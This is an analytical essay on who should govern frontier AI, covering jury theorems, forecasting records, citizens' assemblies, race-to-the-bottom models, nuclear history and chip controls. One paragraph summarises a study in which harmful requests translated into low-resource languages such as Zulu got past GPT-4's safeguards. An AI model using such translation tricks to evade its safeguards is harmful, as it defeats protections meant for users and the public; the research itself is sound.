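The danger of a coup is a reason to share power, but it doesn't require sharing it with everyone. Forethought argues that the median leader in a coalition of democracies is much less likely to want authoritarian rule than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five did would be about 1 in 1,100. But Forethought's plan gives the United States a majority of the votes on ordinary decisions, so the risk for those would still be 10%. The other eight leaders could try to prevent abuse only through the rules for major decisions, the shared keys and the shutdown switches.

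The leaders' chances are also unlikely to be independent. Nord and colleagues list the United States and Britain among 44 countries that are becoming less democratic. In 2025, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, and it now counts as an electoral democracy. Since 2000, V-Dem has recorded only six larger one-year falls in any country, and coups caused all six. These ratings depend on experts' judgements, and they show American elections largely unaffected. Even so, a permanent list of trustworthy democracies looks risky if the member with the most votes can change this much in a year. A coalition could suspend members that stop meeting its standards, but suspending the United States would be hard because it hosts half of the computers.

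### Citizens in place of rulers

A council could give votes to citizens instead of rulers, for example through a global assembly chosen by lottery. Such an assembly would have no police or army, so its members could not use a model against their own people. Their governments would gain neither a vote nor a claim to the technology.

The lottery would still include people from autocracies. If it drew 100 people in proportion to population, about 74 would live in autocracies, 28 of them in countries without multiparty elections for the executive. Some governments would try to choose the candidates themselves or stop their citizens from attending. Organisers could invite people directly, and a secret ballot would protect members from punishment for a particular vote. Neither would help much if the police had threatened a member's family before she left, and her vote may then be little more than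 an extra vote for her government.

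## Whether wider participation improves judgment about AI risk

The safety objection is that newcomers might do harm. Defenders of wider participation reply that newcomers also prevent mistakes, so including them is itself a safety measure. They argue that individual errors tend to cancel out when there are more judges, that people with different backgrounds notice different dangers, and that outsiders have less to gain from going ahead. A council might benefit in only one of these ways.

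### Counting heads

The argument from numbers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance p of choosing correctly, p is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. With an odd number n of voters, the chance that the majority is right is

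Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right 25% of the time and the majority of 101 only 2%. More voters amplify whichever way the voters already lean.

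As with votes on a release, the errors are unlikely to be independent if everyone relies on one safety test. Suppose, for illustration, that in 80% of cases the test gives a fair picture, and each voter then has a 70% chance of being right. In the other 20% it is misleading, and each voter has only a 20% chance. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but a large majority is now much less reliable:

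| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one shared test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 80% |

Beyond about a hundred voters, the majority is right unless the test they share is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this kind, which they sum up as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". If a very large council split equally among three independent tests of the same quality instead of sharing one, its majority would be right about 90% of the time. Adding two more teams of inspectors would therefore improve the council's accuracy more than adding any number of voters.

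New members may also be worse judges than the old ones. An expert who is right 80% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, because the vote is right only 74% of the time. It takes a majority vote of 17 of the weaker judges to match the expert. This is a good argument for a small council, provided that someone can identify the expert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others but denies that anyone can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are.

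### The record of forecasters

Estlund's doubt looks reasonable for AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes (Karger et al., *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another but hardly narrowed the gap.

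Nobody can score those estimates yet, but the participants also made predictions that can now be checked. According to the institute's later review, the superforecasters put the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups' estimates were far too low, though the experts' was closer. Averaging the two would have given about 5%, which is less accurate than the experts' estimate alone.

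Experts have also overestimated AI progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within about five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after that. The general public has made few predictions that can be checked, since polls mostly ask how people feel about AI. This record gives little reason to trust a small group of experts with the whole decision, but no reason to think a larger group would have foreseen the progress of the last few years.

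### What different judges notice

Adding judges who think differently might help more than simply adding judges. Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed to have proved in 2004 that "diversity trumps ability" when groups solve problems. They began with a computer simulation in which problem-solvers look for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged around a circle. Each problem-solver has three step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. It checks the value that many points ahead, moves there if the value is higher, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. A team of ten chosen at random from the 6,840 possible problem-solvers did better than a team of the ten with the best average results.

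In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result but rejected the explanation given for it. Her paper includes examples of both groups, and their step lengths suggest why the random group wins. The ten best problem-solvers use only ten of the twenty possible step lengths between them, because successful problem-solvers resemble each other. The random ten use nineteen, so as a group they get stuck less often.

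Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing the lists position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible score on that measure, they did worse than the median random group. She concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, a familiar idea in computer science. Her test is stronger evidence against the measure than against the general idea that diversity helps, because the measure treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same steps.

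Her criticism of the theorem is more damaging. Hong and Page assume that each problem-solver sometimes fails, that whenever one is stuck another can make progress, and that several copies of one problem-solver do no better than a single copy. It follows almost at once that a group containing everybody beats a group of identical copies of the best. The proof also requires an unlimited supply of copies. Thompson's example has only six different problem-solvers. Fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six, while the fifty best of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same one. A government could not appoint a committee of identical members, so the theorem has very little bearing on real committees.

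*Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Framework* (2023) takes the criticism further by proving simple versions of the theorem that don't involve probability. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), however, calls Thompson's objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, but finds considerable value in her point about randomness. Even if the theorem is valid, its assumptions may not fit AI. Hong and Page assume that all problem-solvers recognise a higher value as soon as one of them reaches it, but people who disagree about a model's dangers have no such number to compare.

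Wider participation can help find faults if the new participants use different methods. If a developer's testers find 70% of a model's dangerous abilities, a second team with the same methods may find the same 70%, but a weaker team that finds only 40% by unrelated methods would raise the total to 82%. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that harmful requests in English got past GPT-4's safeguards less than 1% of the time, compared with 79% when an attacker could try several less common languages, such as Zulu. A developer with more testers from southern Africa might have noticed this flaw sooner, but finding it didn't require Zulu speakers, since the three researchers worked at an American university and used Google Translate.

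This benefit can easily be lost in a vote. If three teams each look for different faults and a council believes only what at least two of them report, it will reject any fault that only one team found, though finding such faults is the reason to have several teams. The argument from diversity therefore supports giving more states the right to inspect and be heard more than it supports giving them votes.

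### People with a stake in going ahead

A well-informed company can still take risks that others would refuse. Consider a hypothetical release that would earn its developer $20 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected damage is $50 billion. But if the developer is worth $1 trillion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 billion and the release looks profitable. Any company that can cause more damage than it can pay for likewise bears only part of the expected loss.

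*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. She adds that the officials who supervise AI companies also have incentives to speed up AI development, because they want to win a race.

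Competition can affect judgment even among people who are worried about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals. According to *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece in Eunews, he was concerned about the pressure to skip steps in oversight and about colleagues who shared his fears but had come to accept the race as a given. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts may be more optimistic because they know more or because they earn their living from AI, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

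The people who study catastrophic risk are also a narrow group. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call the field elitist in the political theorist Hélène Landemore's sense, meaning that its members have decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce such a group. They point to the field's dependence on a few technology billionaires. Open Philanthropy, which two of them founded, had by then given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

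Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that the definition of existential risk has unusual values built into it. The most influential definition includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. It therefore covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Most people would probably rank those two outcomes very differently. Someone who accepts the definition has a reason to fear a permanent halt to AI almost as much as a disaster caused by AI, and will weigh a delay with that in mind. In the published version of their paper (2024), Cremer and Kemp also say that the approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

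None of this shows that the field's estimates are wrong. As Cremer and Kemp say, how representative a view is has no bearing on whether it is true. Both were working at leading institutes in the field, so insiders were at least able to criticise it. Many of the loudest warnings about AI have also come from people with money or careers invested in it.

Outsiders have interests of their own. A government without an AI industry loses little from blocking a safe model, and one with a weaker industry may gain from it. A mixed council would still be less one-sided than a council of developers, because its members' interests conflict. Promising excluded states a share of the profits from each release could change this, because they too would have a reason to approve it.

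### What deliberation has shown so far

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery, gives them information and time to discuss it, and asks them for recommendations. Taiwan held one in 2024 on scam advertisements made with AI. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do. It chose 447 people from those who answered, so that the group matched the population statistically, and seated them at tables of ten. An idea could go forward only if its author convinced the nine others at the table. AI systems helped run the discussion but contributed no opinions.

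In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, who designs assemblies and has advised OpenAI on public participation, reviews AI companies' own experiments. She reports that in 2022 Meta and Stanford brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Later forums on AI chatbots had more than 1,000 participants each. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a model should follow, then trained a model on the answers. That model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard model. Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week.

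These exercises show that large numbers of people can discuss AI in an orderly way and that companies can use their answers. The Anthropic experiment comes closest to showing that participation improves a result, but it measured bias. Telling a dangerous model from a safe one is a different skill, and testing whether ordinary people have it is harder because it may take years to find out who was right.

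As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who share their sources during deliberation each gain a broader basis for their opinion, but their opinions also become more alike. Members of an assembly can learn from the best-informed among them if she is right, but talking won't help much if everyone is relying on a misleading briefing.

### A witness credible to all

The most ambitious proposal would let citizens influence how fast frontier AI develops. It goes back to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), an essay published during the first wave of alarm about ChatGPT. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) made a similar case and noted that a global assembly was already being set up for climate change.

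The newest version is Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published eleven days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. They argue that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because American laboratories are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. The fear that China would win is the main argument against regulating the laboratories, so ending the race with China would remove the best excuse for the race between laboratories.

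Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a problem named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and will take the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

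A side's willingness to slow down depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each side, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A side that thinks its rival will slow down with probability q expects 4q from slowing down, so it will do so only if q is above 75%. It needs good evidence about the rival, rather than a world government to force it. Landemore and Tang say such evidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators now being embedded in the laboratories could verify what happens there, but the laboratories engage them and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust their conclusions. The proposed witness is a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

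The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5, each side would race even if it were certain that the other would slow down. That is a prisoner's dilemma, which a witness can't solve. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma than the first game. Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead that might also ruin the leader is worth less than it appears. They may be right, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated won't agree, so the assembly would first have to change minds about the danger.

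Even if citizens chosen by lottery were trusted, they also couldn't tell by looking at a data centre whether a training run had stopped. They would depend on the evaluators' reports, and hearing a hundred honest people repeat a report would give Beijing no more reason to believe it. The assembly would be a more useful witness if it appointed the evaluators and decided what they should look for. Even then, Washington might doubt that Chinese members could speak freely.

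Time is another difficulty. In August, Landemore wrote that a global in-person process would be the right choice if there were a few years to spare, but that there might not be. She proposed starting with a consultation through the big AI platforms, which could produce a draft statement of principles within months. People would then revise the draft through online deliberation, and national assemblies followed by a global one would make the final decision. The result would have no legal force. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which others can cite against them.

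### Technical questions and prepared answers

An obvious objection to wider participation is that the subject is too technical. A nurse, for example, has no particular reason to know whether a safeguard will work. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this for some tasks. It advises against asking assemblies to diagnose an incident, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge and could involve sensitive information. It says they are better suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it will bear, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and judging afterwards whether officials stayed within those limits.

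This division fits the jury theorem fairly well. The question of whether a safeguard will hold has a correct answer, and adding people who are more often wrong than right about it would make a council's judgment worse. How much risk a country should accept for a new medicine is partly a question of values, on which an engineer has no special authority. The American public seems to want something similar. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites polls in which nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent, and a survey in which Americans trust independent experts to handle it more than they trust the government or the industry.

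But the two kinds of question are hard to keep apart. To decide whether a 1% risk is acceptable, an assembly first needs an estimate of the risk, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of about eight on the extinction question. If the assembly receives only one estimate, whoever chose that estimate has already taken much of the assembly's power.

More teaching only partly solves this. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans three months of training before they select the principles that models must follow to win federal contracts. They would choose among finished texts, which is easier than writing them. However, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, so all 100 members would learn from a single source that the industry helped write. Opposing teams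 of experts who could question each other in front of the members would be a better protection.

Someone could also manipulate the members directly. Nobody can bribe or groom them before the lottery, because nobody knows who will be drawn, but afterwards 100 people are an easier target than an electorate of millions. Consultations run by AI models are open to manipulation on a larger scale. Landemore reports that when The Economist compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent in any of the 88 countries surveyed. A model that summarises humanity's opinions could therefore shift them towards its own, and the company that owns the model would also have an interest in the result.

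The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should study the lasting publics on which democracy depends. Unlike a trade union or a newspaper, an assembly that disbands after its report can't object when a government ignores it. One modest way to combine the two approaches is to have citizens deliberate as part of an ongoing institution. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls for community assemblies to feed into the UN's regular dialogue on AI governance.

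### Publics and governments that want growth

Correcting errors does not always make decisions more cautious. A world assembly might well approve models that an American one would refuse. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand said that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Landemore expects a consultation to find more emphasis on development in Africa and India, and more on precaution in the West.

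These people are not necessarily mistaken. A country with one doctor per 10,000 people gains more from a medical model than a country with forty per 10,000, so it can reasonably accept a higher risk. The Ipsos question was also about ordinary products, so the answers don't show what people think of a system that can attack a power grid.

The effect of wider participation also depends on who makes the decisions now. The American government is in charge, and it has rejected a slowdown. China's government has also pushed back against calls for restraint. The American public is more cautious. Across five national polls in 2026, Hendrix found that between 55% and 77% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, although each poll worded the question differently. Austin cites another poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Adding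 other governments that put growth first would therefore change less than the surveys suggest, but adding ordinary Americans might change more.

If the present decision-makers became more careful, though, newcomers could outvote them. In the earlier example, a release needs four votes from a council of five, so two cautious members can block it. If ten members join and the threshold becomes nine of 15, ten newcomers who all want growth can approve a release even if the original five object. A council could guard against this by also requiring a majority within each region, which would give every region a veto over releases.

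## Whether exclusion drives states to defect and race

States that have no vote in a council can still act outside it. Defenders of a broad voice say the safety objection counts the dangers of admitting more states but assumes that those left out will do nothing. They think exclusion can itself lead to more and less careful holders of frontier AI, in five steps:

1. A few governments and companies decide about frontier AI without the other states.
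2. An excluded government fears that they will cut off AI services it depends on, or use better systems to dominate it.
3. It starts its own programme.
4. Because it is behind, it saves time by taking fewer precautions.
5. The world has one more holder of the technology, outside any agreement.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time to solve the alignment problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The race would also draw money and people away from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

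Exclusion need not lead to a race, and an excluded state has options besides its own programme. It could steal a model, which would give another state a frontier model much faster than research would. It could sabotage the leader's project, which would not give it a model but could start a war. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give the risk of war the same high rating whether states hold AI back by threatening sabotage or the US government races for sole control. The excluded state could also buy AI from the leader's rival, which is less dangerous unless the rival hands over the weights. Or it could accept whatever the leader offers, on the leader's terms.

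### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build a powerful AI first. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

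A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases the lower safety costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

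s = µ/(en), or full safety if this is above 1

In this version of the model, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves their safety. A treaty that doubled the number of teams but halved their enmity would therefore leave the risk unchanged.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 2, an arbitrary choice, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages.

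| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk, no team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

If exclusion turned two moderately hostile teams into five very hostile ones, and each knew only its own capability, the risk would rise from 19% to 67%. But the number of teams and their enmity are inputs to the model, so we can't use it to find out whether exclusion would increase either. Someone who favours a small council can accept every figure in the table and still conclude that the leaders should stop other states from getting chips.

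More teams can also make the race safer. When µ = 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race differently and does not find that more teams make it safer, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that ignores safety and therefore wins.

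### What rivals know about each other

The last column of the table supports the safety objection. Teams that learn how close their rivals are may cut safety measures to stay ahead, so a council could make the race more dangerous by telling every member how capable each laboratory's models are. Members would need some of that information to vote on a release.

The result has exceptions. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability but 42% if each also knows the other's. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement. And the model covers only knowledge of capabilities, so it leaves out reports that a safeguard has failed, which may make rivals more careful.

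Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Two states compete, and the one with better performance usually wins but not always. If its lead is d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 95% chance if m is 6. Cutting safety is more tempting when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

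Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities depends on m. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer below that. States that discover they are close in capability cut safety sharply, while those that discover they are far apart compete less. For most excluded states the capability gap is enormous, so knowing its size should discourage them from racing. The warning about information therefore applies mainly to the United States and China, the two states that would sit on the small council.

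Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s to illustrate the effect of a wide gap. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US government, which believed it was far behind, built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But they use the space race as their example of a close race, and it began in the same year with the same Soviet rockets, so the two cases are useful illustrations of the model but a weak test of it.

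A third result is less reassuring about states that are far behind, because the risk grows if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. That seems likely for AI, since a model that comes second can still help someone make a pathogen.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, focus on the state that is behind. If it is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up. The dangerous case is a bitter rival close enough to win by cutting corners on safety, which describes China much better than Portugal or Kenya.

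In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager also propose a deal to keep the laggard out of the race. The laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This can work where a promise of money would not, because the laggard stays capable enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. But when being first is very valuable, the deal requires a gap between the two states that is neither too small nor too large. If the laggard is too far behind to threaten to race, it has little to offer the leader.

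### Britain, France and India

Britain's nuclear weapons program is the best-known example of exclusion driving a state to develop a technology on its own. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue atomic cooperation after the war, but in August 1946 the McMahon Act barred Americans from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested it in October 1952.

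Britain had motives besides exclusion, although the order of events looks like exclusion followed by defection. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, had argued in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. His government approved a reactor to make plutonium that December, eight months before the McMahon Act. Britain also kept its wartime veto over American use of the bomb until January 1948. Having a formal say, at least one that the US Congress did not know about, evidently did not stop the British programme.

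Compensation did not stop Britain's bomb programme either. In 1949 the US government offered to make American-built bombs available if Britain cut back its own programme. The British military chiefs refused because they thought a great power should not depend on another country for such a weapon. Talks about a compromise ended after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in early 1950.

Exclusion did affect how Britain proceeded. British engineers had to rediscover much of what the Americans already knew. In the 1950s they hurried to build a hydrogen bomb, partly to persuade the United States to resume sharing, and ran the reactors at Windscale with smaller safety margins to make material for it. One of the reactors caught fire in October 1957 and spread radioactive material over England and beyond. In 1958, after British hydrogen-bomb tests, the United States agreed to share weapons information again.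 The independent programme had ended Britain's exclusion, which could encourage other excluded states to build their own.

In September 1958 Charles de Gaulle proposed that France, Britain and the United States decide together on world strategy, including the use of nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower declined. The previous French government had already ordered a nuclear test for early 1960, so his agreement would have come too late to prevent the first French bomb. De Gaulle also refused American missiles in 1963, because he wanted a force that no ally could control. By then France had helped Israel build the reactor at Dimona, and Israel is widely believed to have made nuclear weapons with plutonium from that reactor.

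India had a voice in the negotiations on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but rejected the result in 1968. Under the treaty, the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, while other members had to renounce them. India called this discriminatory. It had also lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb in 1964. India sought a guarantee of protection but did not get one it considered adequate. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

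A vote on a nuclear council would not have stopped China from building a bomb. A treaty with equal terms for all states or a credible security guarantee might have made more difference. India's case supports the objection's premise about diffusion, because India used a reactor supplied by Canada to make a weapon.

### States that accepted protection

Most states did not follow these three. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Argentina and Brazil as countries that had the technical ability but did not think a race was worth the risk.

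Other states renounced nuclear weapons under American protection. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make them on its territory, joined NATO the next year and signed the non-proliferation treaty in 1969. It also wanted to be consulted, and from 1966 it had a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which discusses nuclear policy but gave it no veto over American weapons.

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when American protection looked doubtful because the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. It largely gave the programme up after the United States put pressure on it, including by threatening the alliance. In 2023, when public support for a South Korean bomb was high, the two governments created a group to consult on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build one.

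Nuclear history offers only limited support for the reply that exclusion drives states to defect and race. Exclusion made the British programme more independent and probably less careful, but Britain, France and India had their own reasons to want the bomb. Being consulted seems to have helped West Germany and South Korea accept going without their own nuclear weapons, though both also had American troops on their soil. A state that fears AI-driven cyberattacks has no obvious equivalent of those troops to reassure it.

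### Who has the computers to race

Far fewer states could race in AI than could have built a nuclear bomb. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), produced by 40 experts for the United Nations, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in all other countries 13.

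These figures cover only known clusters, grouped by location, and a cluster in one country may serve a company from another. Still, if ten other countries divided the remaining 10% equally, each would have 1/75 of the American total.

They could reach a given level of capability later, as the computation needed for it falls. If the requirement falls by two thirds a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a country with a 75th of America's computing power could match a given American model in about four years. A coalition with the whole 10% could do so in just under two. The same method puts China about a year and a half behind, more than twice Transformer's estimate of seven months, so the calculation probably overstates the delay.

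Excluded countries could hardly expect to win a race, since the Americans would have moved on by the time they caught up, but they could add to the danger without winning. A model that can help design a pathogen can still do so four years later, although defences may have improved. A state that wants independence sooner can download an open-weight model, which nobody can take back. Exclusion might therefore lead many states to acquire older models before any of them builds another frontier laboratory.

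A few excluded states could slow the leaders instead of racing them. The UN panel notes that single companies hold at least 80% of the market at several points in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips. This gives the Dutch and Taiwanese governments bargaining power that most excluded states lack.

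### How China responded to chip controls

Of the countries denied American technology, only China is clearly racing in AI. The US government restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and limited China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022. But the Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the restrictions did not create that ambition.

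The export controls seem to have encouraged Chinese suppliers. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) cites an annual report in which Nvidia, the American chip designer, said it had effectively been shut out of China's data-centre market and that this had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers. In July 2026 Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links many of its chips to train large models. Nvidia has an interest in blaming the controls, and China's 15% share of computing power suggests that they also hold Chinese companies back. The controls may have slowed the race while making China a more independent rival in the long run.

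The US chip controls also differ from the exclusion in the safety objection, because the US government denied China chips, not just a vote. A state could keep chips from a rival and still agree with it on when to stop a dangerous model.

### Sovereignty and the World AI Cooperation Organization

After the US directive of June 2026, European politicians called for AI of their own. These calls express the third step of the chain, but carrying it out would require building a frontier model, which is much harder. Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the United Nations, wrote in the Hindustan Times that the restrictions had shown access to be an instrument of power, but he did not want India to produce every chip and model at home. He recommended keeping sensitive public systems under Indian law, working with several partners, and seeking subsidised computing power and joint safety testing.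 These measures would hedge against dependence without necessarily making anyone less careful.

Other states turned to China. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founding signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). The next day, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

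Each member has one vote in WAICO's council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, questions how equal the members will be. The headquarters are in Shanghai, the agreement doesn't limit how much of the budget one donor can supply, and there is no permanent body of independent technical experts. The agreement also covers only civilian AI. Nothing in the published terms she describes lets members block the release of a Chinese model.

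WAICO is weak evidence that exclusion leads to racing. China proposed it in 2025, a year before the June directive, and its members may have joined mainly to get training and technology. The Tehran Times reported that an Iranian official at WAICO's first summit called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to computing power and models. If the organisation provides that access, states that Washington shuts out will have another supplier, and American restrictions will be less effective.

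Some countries want to deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains, in June and then became a founding member of WAICO. According to Sytnik, the US government drafted a warning that states belonging to both groups could lose their place in Pax Silica. That would push Kazakhstan towards one of the two suppliers but would not give it the means to compete with either.

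### Making market access conditional

Middle powers, which have large economies but no frontier laboratories to match the American and Chinese ones, could also use access to their markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union to act together. AI companies would get access to these countries' combined markets only if they accepted pre-release testing and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

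This would give excluded states the right to decide whether a model is released in their own markets, without waiting for Washington or Beijing to grant it. It would not protect them from a model released elsewhere, since a criminal abroad could use that model against a hospital in Lisbon. To prevent that, the coalition would have to demand that the company delay the release everywhere.

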